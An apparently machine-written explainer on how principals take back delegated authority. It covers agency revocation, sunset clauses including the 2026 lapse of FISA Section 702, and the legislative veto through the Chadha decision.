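# Sunset Clauses, Legislative Vetoes and Recall Powers: How Delegated Authority Is Taken Back

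## Delegated power and the ways of taking it back

In delegation, one person or body (the principal) gives another (the delegate) the authority to act in its place. For example, a legislature lets a minister write regulations, voters let a mayor run a city for four years, and shareholders let directors run a company.

Most principals who delegate power keep some way to take it back, such as an expiry date or a vote to remove the office-holder. Some of these ways are much harder to use than others, and a right that exists on paper may be of little use by the time the principal wants it. Power is retrievable when the principal can take it back in practice, soon enough to matter and without excessive expense or disruption. Lawyers and political scientists have long studied this problem, and it has recently come up again with AI agents, which are AI systems that act on someone's behalf.

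### Why principals delegate, and what they risk

In 2023, US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined parents who leave their young children with a babysitter, hand her a credit card and tell her to make sure the kids have fun. The sitter takes them to an amusement park for two days of rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Justice Neil Gorsuch returned to the example in a separate opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about the president's power to set tariffs. Both justices think the sitter probably went too far, but they disagree about why. Barrett relies on common sense about what the parents meant. Gorsuch replies that rollercoasters plainly are fun, so the parents' words cover the trip. He thinks the sitter was wrong because she was using someone else's authority, and anyone who does that needs clear permission before doing something out of the ordinary.

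The parents had decent reasons for giving her the card. They wanted time to themselves, and she would be there when the children got hungry. Legislatures delegate for similar reasons. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Justifications for delegating legislative power* (2016) lists three situations in which lawyers generally accept delegation: when parliament is short of time, when the rules are too technical or detailed for a statute, and when circumstances are changing fast. Australia's financial regulator told the commission that statutes alone could not keep up with financial innovation. Delegates now make far more of Australia's law than its parliaments make directly.

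Even critics of delegation accept the need for it. *Democracy Denied?*, a House of Lords committee report of 2021, criticises ministers at length for taking too much power from Parliament. The committee objected especially to "Henry VIII powers", which let a minister rewrite an Act of Parliament by regulation. But it agreed with its predecessors in 1993 that Parliament could never scrutinise the mass of detail in regulations if that detail all had to go into Acts.

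Delegation is risky for the principal because the delegate knows more and may want something different. *Delegation* (2013), a textbook chapter on models of policy-making, describes the legislature's choice as a trade-off between this risk and the benefit that an expert can pick a policy that better fits the facts. *Agency Theory*, an encyclopedia article, divides what the principal cannot see into "hidden characteristics" and "hidden action". Parents hiring a babysitter, for example, cannot tell beforehand whether she is reckless, and they cannot see what she does while they are out. Good incentives and some monitoring reduce the damage. Monitoring also matters for taking power back, since a principal who never learns that the delegate has misused its power has no reason to withdraw it.

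Courts offer some protection by reading grants of power narrowly. Gorsuch cites an English case of 1827, *Attwood v. Munnings*, in which a merchant had authorised an agent in writing to act "generally" for him. The judges held that the agent could not accept debts in the merchant's name because the document did not expressly allow it. But narrow reading does not help a principal who gave a power in plain words and now regrets it.

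### Four questions

Four questions bring out most of what matters about any tool for taking power back:

1. Who must act?
2. By what majority?
3. What happens to the power if nobody acts?
4. What takes over once the power is gone?

Each additional chamber or official that must consent to the withdrawal of delegated power gives the delegate another chance to find an ally who will block it. Similarly, if either parent can dismiss a babysitter, one angry parent can end her job, but if both must agree, she keeps it as long as one of them likes her.

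The UK Parliament has two main procedures for controlling ministers' regulations, and they differ in the default outcome, which is what happens if Parliament does nothing. Under the negative procedure, the minister usually makes the regulation first, and it stays law unless either House votes against it. Under the affirmative procedure, the minister usually presents a draft, which cannot become law until both Houses approve it. For urgent measures during Brexit and the pandemic, ministers used a hybrid in which a regulation can take effect at once but lapses, usually after 28 or 40 days, unless Parliament approves it by then.

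The default outcome probably deserves more attention than the other three answers, because legislatures are busy, voters have other concerns, and usually nobody acts.

A principal that takes back a power also takes back the work that goes with it. Parents who send the sitter home at nine o'clock have to be there to look after the children themselves. Similarly, a parliament that takes back the power to write financial rules must deal with technical detail for which it had neither the time nor the knowledge. If no one is ready to do the work, the principal may leave the power where it is, despite its misgivings.

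Principals can also choose whether to withdraw a single decision, the delegated power or the delegate. If the parents telephone and forbid the amusement park, they block one decision, but the sitter still has the card tomorrow. If they ask for the card back, they end the delegation itself, which is usually called revocation. If they replace the sitter with her cousin and give him the same card, they remove the delegate but keep the power in place. People confuse these in political argument. A legislature that strikes down one regulation leaves the minister with the power to write another, and voters who remove a governor leave the governor's powers to the successor.

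### Dismissing an agent

The easiest case is the common law of agency, the judge-made rules about people who act for others in business, which calls the delegate an "agent." The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of the rules that American courts apply, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control.

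A principal may revoke an agent's authority by telling the agent, whatever their contract says, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice. If the contract promised the agent another two years, the principal owes damages for breaking it, but the agent's authority still ends.

If the principal does nothing, the agent's authority normally continues. It lapses, however, when circumstances have changed so much that the agent ought to realise the principal would no longer agree. It also ends once the agent has notice that an individual principal has died.

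The UK Supreme Court's *Bailey and another v Angove's PTY Limited* (2016) shows how far the English version of the rule goes. Angove's, an Australian winemaker, sold wine through an English company, D&D Wines, which collected the price from retailers and kept a 5 per cent commission. In April 2012 D&D went into administration, an insolvency procedure, while two retailers still owed about A$875,000. Two days later Angove's gave notice ending D&D's authority and announced that it would collect the money itself. D&D's liquidators objected because they wanted to collect the money, deduct the commission and leave Angove's to claim the remaining 95 per cent as an ordinary creditor of the insolvent company.

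The Court of Appeal sided with the liquidators because it read into the contract a right to go on collecting. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Lord Sumption wrote that the parties' agreement alone could never make an agent's authority irrevocable. He reasoned that an agent can commit the principal as if the principal had agreed in person, and that such a relationship depends on loyalty. Letting the agent carry on after dismissal would force the relationship on a principal who no longer wants it, which courts refuse to do. Angove's could also collect the money itself, which answers the fourth question.

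### When the principal cannot revoke

The classic source for the main exception is *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1823. Lewis Rousmanier borrowed $1,450 from Hunt in January 1820 and another $700 in March. As security, he gave Hunt powers of attorney authorising him to sell Rousmanier's interest in two ships, the *Nereus* and the *Industry*, in Rousmanier's name. Rousmanier had offered a mortgage, but a lawyer advised that a power of attorney was just as good and would avoid changing the ships' papers. Rousmanier died insolvent in May, having repaid $200, and his administrators forbade the sale.

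Chief Justice John Marshall began from the general rule that a person who grants a power of attorney may revoke it at any time, and that his death also revokes it. Rousmanier could not have revoked this power while he lived, because it secured a debt. But Hunt could sell the ships only in Rousmanier's name, and a sale can't be made in the name of a dead man. The power would have survived Rousmanier's death only if he had coupled it with an interest in the ships themselves, because a person who holds title can sell in his own name. Hunt had an interest only in the proceeds of the sale, so he held a "naked power" that ended when Rousmanier died.

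Modern American law is more favorable to lenders. The American Law Institute recognizes a "power given as security" even if the holder has no title to anything. The power must protect a title or secure the performance of a duty, and the holder must have either received it when that title or duty arose or given something of value for it. Such a power survives its maker's death if the duty does. A debt survives the debtor's death, so today Hunt would probably keep his power over both ships. It would end when someone paid the debt, he gave up the power, or a sale became illegal or impossible.

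Under English law, an agent's authority is irrevocable only if the parties agreed that it would be and intended it to secure an interest of the agent's own, such as a debt. The hope of earning future commission does not count, although a debt for commission already earned may. Nearly every agent has a stake in keeping the job, and if that were enough, hardly any principal could dismiss an agent. A lender who holds a power as security is in a different position, because the arrangement is meant to prevent the borrower from revoking the power.

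### Acts done after dismissal

Suppose the parents once told the corner shop to put whatever the sitter buys on their account. They dismiss her on Friday. If she charges a hundred dollars' worth of sweets to the account on Saturday, and the shopkeeper hasn't heard about the dismissal, the parents owe the money.

The sitter no longer has actual authority, but she still has apparent authority, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that someone may act for the principal. Under the American Law Institute's rule, apparent authority continues after dismissal until the outsider can no longer reasonably hold that belief. The California Code reaches a similar result with a different test, under which a good-faith transaction binds the principal if the other party had no "actual knowledge" of the revocation. Read literally, this protects even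 a shopkeeper who should have guessed that the sitter had been dismissed.

The shop still gets its money, but the parents can pursue the sitter, who had a duty to stay within her actual authority. So even in the simplest case, a principal who wants to withdraw authority has to tell both the agent and everyone who deals with the agent. Telling everyone else may be hard if he has forgotten whom he once told about the agent's authority.

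### The tools side by side

Public principals can seldom take power back this easily. They act by vote, and Congress may have to override the veto of the president who holds the power in order to repeal it, as Gorsuch pointed out in the US Supreme Court's tariff case. Among the main tools, only the sunset clause ends the delegate's power when no one acts.

| Tool | What it ends | Default outcome | Majority required |
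|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of an agent at common law | The delegation | Authority continues | None; the principal acts alone |
| Sunset clause (an expiry date written into the law) | The delegation | Power ends | None to end it; a legislative majority to renew it |
| Legislative veto (a vote that cancels an executive action without a new law) | One decision | Decision stands | Usually a simple majority, in one house or both depending on the statute |
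| Repeal by the US Congress | The delegation | Power continues | Both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses against a veto |
| Congressional Review Act (fast-track repeal of a US agency's rule) | One decision | Rule stands | Simple majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both against a veto |
| EU objection to a delegated act (a European Commission rule that supplements or amends a law) | One decision | Rule takes effect | A majority of all members of the European Parliament, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council |
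| EU revocation | The delegation | Delegation continues, up to any expiry date | The same as for an objection |
| Recall election | The delegate's tenure | Official serves out the term | Enough signatures on a petition, then usually a majority of votes cast |
| Removal of a company director | The delegate's tenure | Director serves out the term | Usually a majority of shareholders' votes |

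## Sunset clauses: power that ends unless renewed

A sunset clause ends a law, a power or a public body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) classes an "overwhelming portion" of the laws Congress enacts as temporary in this sense, although courts and scholars ignored the clauses for many years.

Early American legislatures also relied on sunset clauses. By the 1770s, most colonial assemblies had a committee that reported which temporary laws needed renewing, and in 1792 George Washington reminded Congress that several laws were about to expire.

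### From enactment to lapse

The legislature first writes an end point into the statute, either a calendar date or an event. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) gives examples of both from the American pandemic laws of 2020. One provision ended on September 30, 2020, and another lasted "during the national emergency." Tying the end to an event offers less protection when the official who holds the power also decides when the emergency is over.

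Before a power is due to expire, the legislature reviews how it has worked. Some statutes require a formal evaluation, and a "conditional" sunset makes expiry depend on the findings. If no evaluation is required, the review consists of whatever hearings the relevant committees have time to hold.

To renew an expiring power, Congress must pass an ordinary bill through both houses and send it to the president. The bill can extend the power unchanged, restrict it, widen it, or make it permanent by removing the expiry date.

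If no renewal passes, the power lapses. The practical effect depends on which older law takes over and on the transition clause, often called a grandfather clause, which lets activities that began before the deadline continue. A broad grandfather clause can keep a power in use long after it has officially ended.

### Powers, agencies and rules

Most sunset clauses in the news end a power. When a surveillance power expires, for example, the intelligence agency that used it keeps its staff, budget and other powers.

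A sunset clause can also end an agency. Congress set the Federal Energy Administration to expire on June 30, 1976, and many American states have put expiry dates on their licensing boards. This is less selective, because the agency's useful work also stops unless the legislature moves it elsewhere.

Finally, a sunset can end an agency's regulation. In April 2025 President Trump ordered several federal energy and environmental agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to write expiry dates into their rules. Under the order, an existing rule would lapse after a year unless the agency extended it, and a new rule would lapse after at most five years unless extended.

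The order leaves renewal to the agency that holds the delegated power, and Congress has no vote. Normally an agency that wants to repeal a rule must propose the repeal, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. If a rule has an expiry date, a president who dislikes it mostly needs the agency to do nothing. So this kind of sunset strengthens the president more than it strengthens the legislature that delegated the power.

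### Who has to find the majority

If a legislature is evenly split over a permanent power, the power stays in force because its opponents don't have the majority needed to repeal it. With the same split of opinion, the power would lapse if it had an expiry date, because its supporters wouldn't have the majority needed to renew it.

Gersen argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in whether they expire if the legislature does nothing, and that this difference is large because passing anything through a legislature takes so much work. With a sunset clause, legislative inertia favors ending the power.

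Members of the First Congress debated whether the Impost Act, a tax on imports, should have an expiry date. Some thought one was pointless, since a later Congress could repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison thought that a revenue law with no end date offended republican principles. He proposed a sunset clause, and Congress adopted it.

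Gerry's answer is strongest when the president holds the power in question, because a president can veto a repeal but not an expiry.

Underhill and Ayres point out that even when a law is set to expire by default, people who benefit from it or have come to rely on it are likely to campaign for its renewal. After ten years, a power may have many supporters it didn't have when the legislature first voted on it.

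### Why make a law temporary?

The US Constitution puts a sunset on army funding by barring Congress from appropriating money for the army for longer than two years at a time. In *Federalist* 26, Alexander Hamilton argued that this limit would make legislators reconsider whether the country needed an army and vote on it in front of their constituents. Each vote would also give the opposition a chance to warn the public if the majority was going too far.

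Gersen illustrates Hamilton's reasoning with military budgets. One permanent law that raises spending by 10 percent a year produces the same budgets as a series of one-year laws that each raise it by 10 percent. But Hamilton thought a coalition working against the public interest would find it harder to win every year than once.

Gersen finds this plausible but far from certain. If a law is plainly bad, a later legislature might well repeal it anyway. Temporary laws may also be easier to pass than permanent ones, and legislators may review them less carefully at renewal. In that case, sunsets could leave a country with more bad law than it would have without them.

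Gersen's own argument relies more on information. Legislators who respond to a new danger, such as terrorism in the autumn of 2001, know little about it and are probably frightened. An expiry date makes them reconsider the law once they know more and have calmed down. It also lets a legislature experiment with a policy without committing to it forever. Gersen concludes that temporary laws should be the normal response in areas like this, where uncertainty is high.

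Sunset clauses have drawbacks, some of which Gersen acknowledges. Each deadline gives interest groups another chance to lobby, and legislators another chance to extract favors from groups that need the renewal. A business has to win a permanent tax break only once, but to keep a five-year one it has to stay on good terms with the tax committee indefinitely.

Sunset clauses also create uncertainty. A company deciding whether to build a plant that will last thirty years would like to know whether the rules will last beyond the decade. The principal benefits from keeping the freedom to change course, but that same freedom makes the future harder for everyone else to predict.

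Sunset clauses sometimes end laws that have determined supporters, without opponents having to pass a repeal. Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years in 1994 and let the ban lapse in 2004, despite proposals to make it permanent. The independent counsel law, under which judges appointed special prosecutors to investigate senior officials, expired in 1999, after both parties had suffered from it.

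### How an expiry date affects the original vote

An expiry date may also help a law pass. Opponents may drop their resistance because they know they will get a second chance to block it, and supporters may accept the deadline to get a deal.

Underhill and Ayres tested this on 1,639 American adults in 2019. Each participant read about one proposed law, on either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The researchers varied at random whether the law leaned liberal, conservative or neither, and whether it had no sunset, an ordinary sunset or a conditional one. They then asked each participant how much he or she supported the law.

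Adding a sunset didn't raise support overall, but it made liberals more willing to accept a conservative law. They also thought better of its sponsors' intentions and were more confident that a future Congress would change the law if it failed. Conservatives thought slightly better of a liberal law's sponsors when it had a sunset, but their support for the law didn't increase. Underhill and Ayres call this lopsided willingness to compromise a "sucker" effect and suggest that it could shift the law in a conservative direction over many years.

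The data offer little support for that last step. The participants were ordinary adults reading about two health policies, and elected politicians, who negotiate for a living, may be harder to win over with an expiry date. Underhill and Ayres say that their explanations for the asymmetry are guesses made after the fact. There seems to be stronger support for the more general finding that an expiry date can reassure some opponents that they will be able to undo the law later. If renewal then turns out to be routine, opponents who accepted the law because of its expiry date will have gained very little in return.

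Sunset clauses can make a law look cheaper while ending very little of it, as the 2017 tax cuts show. Congress set an expiry date of December 2025 for 23 sections that lowered individual income taxes. The law was projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years with its various sunsets and $2.2 trillion without them. Budget watchdogs complained that the dates hid the true cost, because a later Congress would probably extend the cuts. In July 2025 Congress made most of them permanent.

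### State agencies and pandemic powers

The word "sunset" caught on in the 1970s, when reformers wanted a way to abolish agencies that had outlived their purpose. Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one within a few years. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took legislators a lot of time, and few led to an agency being abolished.

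Texas kept its 1977 law, which gives most state agencies an expiry date, usually twelve years away. Before that date, the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission study the agency and publish recommendations. The commission, made up mostly of legislators, holds hearings, and the legislature then considers a bill to continue the agency, generally with changes. If the bill fails, the agency has about a year to wind up its affairs.

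Most agencies survive, so the review serves mainly as a regular occasion for reform. But this requires a real threat of abolition, and in 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick used that threat to push for a special session on unrelated measures he wanted. The Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, was about to expire, and Patrick held back the bill that would have saved it, though nobody wanted to abolish the board. He got the session, and the board survived.

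Two years later the legislature failed to renew the state board that licensed plumbers. Governor Greg Abbott kept the board operating by executive order until 2021, arguing that Texas still needed plumbers to recover from Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Both episodes show why it matters what takes over when a power ends. If nothing does, the threat to let the power lapse isn't very credible, and officials will look for ways around the lapse.

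The UK Parliament put a two-year sunset clause in the Coronavirus Act 2020, which it passed in less than a week. The Act also gave the House of Commons a vote every six months on whether its temporary powers should continue. Members voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020, after a 90-minute debate, and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. Most of the remaining temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022.

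It is hard to say how much the six-monthly votes achieved. The margins suggest that renewal was routine, although many members may have thought the powers were still necessary. Ministers had also imposed England's lockdowns mainly under a 1984 statute, so a Commons vote to reject the Coronavirus Act would not have lifted them.

### Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

Section 702 is probably the best-documented example of a power that has repeatedly come up for renewal. It lets US intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad with the help of American communications companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly works in secret, approves the program's procedures for up to a year at a time rather than issuing an order for each target.

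The agencies inevitably collect the messages of Americans who talk to the targets, and the FBI can search the results for an American's messages without a warrant. For almost two decades, critics in both parties have wanted to require a warrant.

Congress created Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and has set a new one at every renewal.

| Deadline | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| End of 2012 | Renewed the power for five years |
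| End of 2017 | Passed a short stopgap, then renewed the power to the end of 2023 |
| End of 2023 | Extended it to April 2024 through the annual defense bill |
| April 19, 2024 | Renewed it for two years, just after the midnight deadline |
| April 20, 2026 | Extended it for ten days |
| April 30, 2026 | Extended it to June 12 |
| June 12, 2026 | Let it lapse |

The deadlines gave Congress its main chances to change the program, although renewal seemed routine until 2026. *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, notes that Congress has usually amended the program through renewal bills. When it renewed the program in 2024, Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searches about Americans into law and banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target.

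The FBI made 119,383 searches about Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, which oversees the intelligence agencies, attributes the low recent numbers largely to technical and policy controls and to staff being careful about the 2024 rules.

In the same renewal, Congress also widened the power by adding drug trafficking to the subjects that count as foreign intelligence and requiring more types of companies to help. The number of targets rose from 291,824 in 2024 to 349,823 in 2025. The agencies' supporters can use a renewal debate to seek broader powers, as critics can to seek limits.

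The next deadline was April 20, 2026. House Republican leaders sought a five-year renewal and the 18-month renewal President Trump had demanded, but both votes failed, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. The bill had tougher penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written statements for searches about Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate declined to take it up, and the next day Congress passed another short extension, which CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) called "a regular ritual for the Hill."

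By early June the two sides seemed to be moving toward a three-year deal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. Then Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew Section 702 while Pulte was the choice. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), from the privacy campaign group EPIC, instead blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. The House rejected an extension on June 11, and Section 702 expired the following night for the first time.

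Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps every existing "order, authorization, or directive" in force until it runs out. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March, only weeks before the original deadline, so the agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027, about nine months after the expiry.

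Companies have little reason to stop cooperating, though some lawmakers worried that they would. The transition clause preserves their protection from lawsuits, and a company that refuses a valid directive faces fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group that wants the program reformed.

There is also a precedent from the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of Section 702 that expired in February 2008. The government asked the surveillance court to make Yahoo obey a directive issued before the expiry, and the court ruled that the directive was still binding. Congress later strengthened the clause. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk," though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid so easily.

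After March 2027, the lapse would generally require the government to get an individual court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government has some 350,000 targets and would have to drop most of them. Six days before the expiry, the Republican chairs of two Senate committees asked the administration to look for other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. A sunset clause ends only the authority that the statute gave, so Congress may take back less power than it expected if the president can claim similar authority from another source.

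The lapse has changed the bargaining. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, and the new Congress is likely to want stricter limits. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the program and is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, has urged Congress to act before the new members arrive. Otherwise, he said, "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, the program's best-known critic, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

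Supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, as Congress did in 2023. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing this. The groups have a point that this weakens the sunset, which is useful because it makes legislators decide whether to keep this particular power. They can't really do that if voting no means voting against the whole defense bill. In mid-November negotiators hadn't settled whether to include the renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and the law was still lapsed in early December.

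### The Patriot Act powers that stayed lapsed

In 2020, three other surveillance powers also lapsed, with less attention. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, let the government demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an intelligence or terrorism investigation and let wiretaps follow a target from phone to phone. In 2004 Congress added a "lone wolf" power to watch foreign terrorists with no known link to a foreign group.

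The original expiry date was the end of 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions after that, some for years and some for a few weeks or months. For more than a decade, the deadlines led to little besides these extensions.

In 2013 the press revealed that the National Security Agency was using the "tangible thing" power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. This complicated the next renewal, and the powers lapsed for a day in June 2015 before Congress revived them with new limits. The sunset probably helped, because it guaranteed critics a vote when the agencies' supporters needed their cooperation. But the vote came almost two years after the revelations. Without the leaks, legislators might well have renewed the powers again with little opposition.

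On March 15, 2020, as Congress turned to the pandemic, the powers expired again. *FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020) noted that April that the government had for years called them critical. The Senate passed a renewal with added privacy protections in May, but Trump threatened to veto it and House leaders dropped the vote. The president could block a renewal as easily as a repeal, but blocking this renewal left the executive branch with less power.

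Most of the affected law went back to its wording of October 25, 2001. The government can now demand business records only from transport carriers, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, and it must have specific facts that link the person concerned to a foreign power. Having this older law to fall back on may be one reason Congress accepted the lapse. The Justice Department had also acknowledged in 2009 that it had never used one of the lapsed powers, the lone wolf provision.

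Unlike the one in Section 702, the grandfather clause here lets the government keep using the expired powers indefinitely for any investigation that began, or any offense that took place, before the deadline. An investigation opened in 2019 could in principle rely on them in 2029. The government can no longer use them for new investigations of later conduct.

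## The legislative veto and INS v. Chadha

A legislative veto lets Congress, or part of it, cancel an executive decision by a vote, without passing a new law or waiting for a sunset clause to take effect. Congress wrote the veto into the same statute that granted the power. It relied on this device for half a century, until the Supreme Court held it unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The ruling left the executive with the power that the veto had limited.

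### Hoover's bargain

President Herbert Hoover wanted to merge and rearrange federal agencies, and he doubted that Congress would do it through ordinary bills. In 1929 he suggested that Congress give him the job and keep some power to approve or revise the results. Many legislators shared his doubts. Senator David Reed told his colleagues in 1932 that if Congress kept the job, "we will fiddle around here all summer trying to satisfy every lobbyist."

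A law Hoover signed on June 30, 1932, let him reorganize agencies by executive order, but each order had to wait before Congress for sixty days. During that time, either house could void all or part of an order by passing a resolution against it. Otherwise, the order took effect.

Fisher (1993), in *The Legislative Veto*, argues that the device became established because presidents wanted it. An ordinary bill can die in committee, and opponents can filibuster or amend it. Hoover's orders faced none of these obstacles and would take effect if Congress did nothing. In return, Congress got an easy way to reject them.

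In December 1932, after losing the election to Franklin Roosevelt, Hoover issued eleven orders to consolidate 58 government activities. The House rejected them all in January because members preferred to leave the reorganization to Roosevelt. Five days later, Hoover vetoed a bill that gave a congressional committee control over large tax refunds. He attached an opinion in which his attorney general also questioned the one-house veto that Hoover had accepted seven months earlier.

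In 1938 Roosevelt insisted that Congress could stop his reorganization plans only by joint resolution, which both houses pass and the president can veto. House members objected that they would be giving the power away by a simple majority but might need two-thirds of both houses to get it back. Once Roosevelt realized that his bill would fail, he agreed to let Congress reject plans by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass but the president doesn't sign. Congress enacted that version in 1939 and went back to a one-house veto in 1949. By 1983 presidents had submitted 115 reorganization plans, and Congress had blocked 23.

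### One house, two houses or a committee

Legislative vetoes came in several forms, with different answers to the questions of who must act and what happens if nobody does.

| Form | Who can block the decision | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-house veto | Either house, by simple resolution | Decision stands | Reorganization plans after 1949 |
| Two-house veto | Both houses, by concurrent resolution | Decision stands | Major arms sales to other countries |
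| Committee veto | One or more committees | Usually the agency can't go ahead | Navy land purchases from 1944 |
| Required approval | Either house, by withholding its vote | Decision fails | Suspended deportations from 1948 |

Congress tried most of these in turn in immigration law. Before 1940, a person facing deportation could stay only if Congress passed a private bill, a law for that one person. One congressman complained in 1937 that the House had spent five and a half hours on four such bills without finishing any. In 1940 Congress let the attorney general suspend a deportation unless both houses objected. From 1948, a suspension failed unless both houses approved it. Within a year the House Judiciary Committee reported that voting on thousands of cases was unworkable, and in 1952 Congress turned to the one-house veto.

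The Supreme Court cited a count of 295 veto procedures in 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975, more than half of them from 1970 onward. After Vietnam and Watergate, Congress attached vetoes to laws on war powers, national emergencies, arms exports and the president's refusal to spend money. It also began to use them against ordinary regulations, such as rules on campaign finance and natural gas prices. In 1976 a bill to let either house veto almost any new regulation fell two votes short of the two-thirds it needed under an expedited House procedure, according to *Chevron and Chadha* (Postell, 2026), a working paper that argues for bringing the veto back.

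Presidents objected to legislative vetoes but kept signing laws that contained them. In 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would treat a legislative veto as advice. Reporters asked his attorney general, Griffin Bell, whether Carter would go ahead with a Middle East arms sale if both houses voted against it. Bell replied that the vote wouldn't bind Carter, but that the administration could still comply out of respect for Congress.

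### How Chadha's case reached the Court

Jagdish Rai Chadha was born in Kenya to a family of Indian origin and held a British passport. He came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and attended university in Ohio. By the time his visa expired in June 1972, he had no right to live in either Kenya or Britain.

The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) began deportation proceedings in October 1973. Chadha admitted that he had overstayed but applied for a suspension of deportation. The law allowed this for a person of good character who had lived in the country for seven years and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. In June 1974 an immigration judge, acting for the attorney general, found that Chadha qualified. The suspension then went to Congress, where either house could veto it until the end of the following session.

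For a year and a half Congress did nothing. On December 12, 1975, a week before the deadline, Representative Joshua Eilberg introduced a resolution against Chadha and five others. He told the House that his committee had reviewed 340 cases and that these six did not meet the legal test, particularly on hardship. The House passed the resolution on December 16 without a debate or a recorded vote. Members had no printed text. Some may not have understood what the resolution did, because a year earlier Eilberg had let a colleague believe that a similar one merely confirmed the attorney general's decision.

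The immigration judge had no authority to rule on whether the veto was constitutional, so in November 1976 he ordered Chadha's deportation. Chadha appealed. The INS, officially his opponent, agreed with him that it was unconstitutional, and the House and Senate joined the case to defend the veto. A federal appeals court ruled for Chadha in 1980, and the Supreme Court did the same on June 23, 1983.

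### The majority's argument

Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six justices. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Congress can legislate in only one way. Both houses must pass a measure, a requirement known as bicameralism, and they must then send it to the president to sign or veto, which is known as presentment.
2. An action is legislative if its purpose and effect are to change the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress.
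3. The House's resolution did this. Without it Chadha would have stayed, and because of it the attorney general had to deport him.
4. The Constitution lists the few occasions when one house may act alone, such as impeachment by the House and the Senate's votes on treaties. Canceling an executive decision isn't one of them.
5. So the resolution needed the votes of both houses and presentment to the president, and it had neither.

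Burger accepted that the veto was convenient and might be useful, but he thought the framers had cared about other things more than efficiency. He wrote that Congress must abide by a delegation of power until it changes or revokes that delegation by law. He added that Congress still had other means of control, including reporting requirements and time limits. In a footnote he quoted James Madison, who had predicted in 1787 that legislatures would limit the duration of laws because repealing them was difficult, so as "to require renewal instead of repeal."

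The argument applies to every form of the legislative veto. A two-house veto satisfies bicameralism but still bypasses the president. Two weeks after Chadha, the Court affirmed a ruling against a two-house veto that applied to the Federal Trade Commission.

The second premise is the most vulnerable. The attorney general's decision to suspend the deportation also changed Chadha's legal rights, so by Burger's definition it looks legislative too. This raises the question of why one house can't reverse a decision that one official can make without a vote of Congress. Burger answered in another footnote that the attorney general is carrying out a law, cannot go beyond its terms, and can be corrected by the courts. A house of Congress exercising a veto does not have these limits.

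Justice Byron White replied that courts didn't review these suspensions in practice, because only the immigrant could appeal and the immigrant had just won. Burger conceded that he knew of no case in which a court had reviewed one. Burger's answer is stronger for ordinary regulations, which companies and campaign groups regularly challenge in court.

### Powell's narrower ground and White's dissent

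Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win but thought the majority had ruled much too broadly. In his view, the House had acted like a court by applying a legal test to six named people, and it had done so without giving them a hearing or a lawyer. He would have struck down the veto for that reason and left open whether Congress could veto a general regulation or a reorganization plan.

White dissented, warning that the ruling doomed nearly 200 other statutory provisions and left Congress with a "Hobson's choice." It could try to write laws detailed enough to cover endless special circumstances, which he considered hopeless, or it could hand its lawmaking to the executive and lose control of it.

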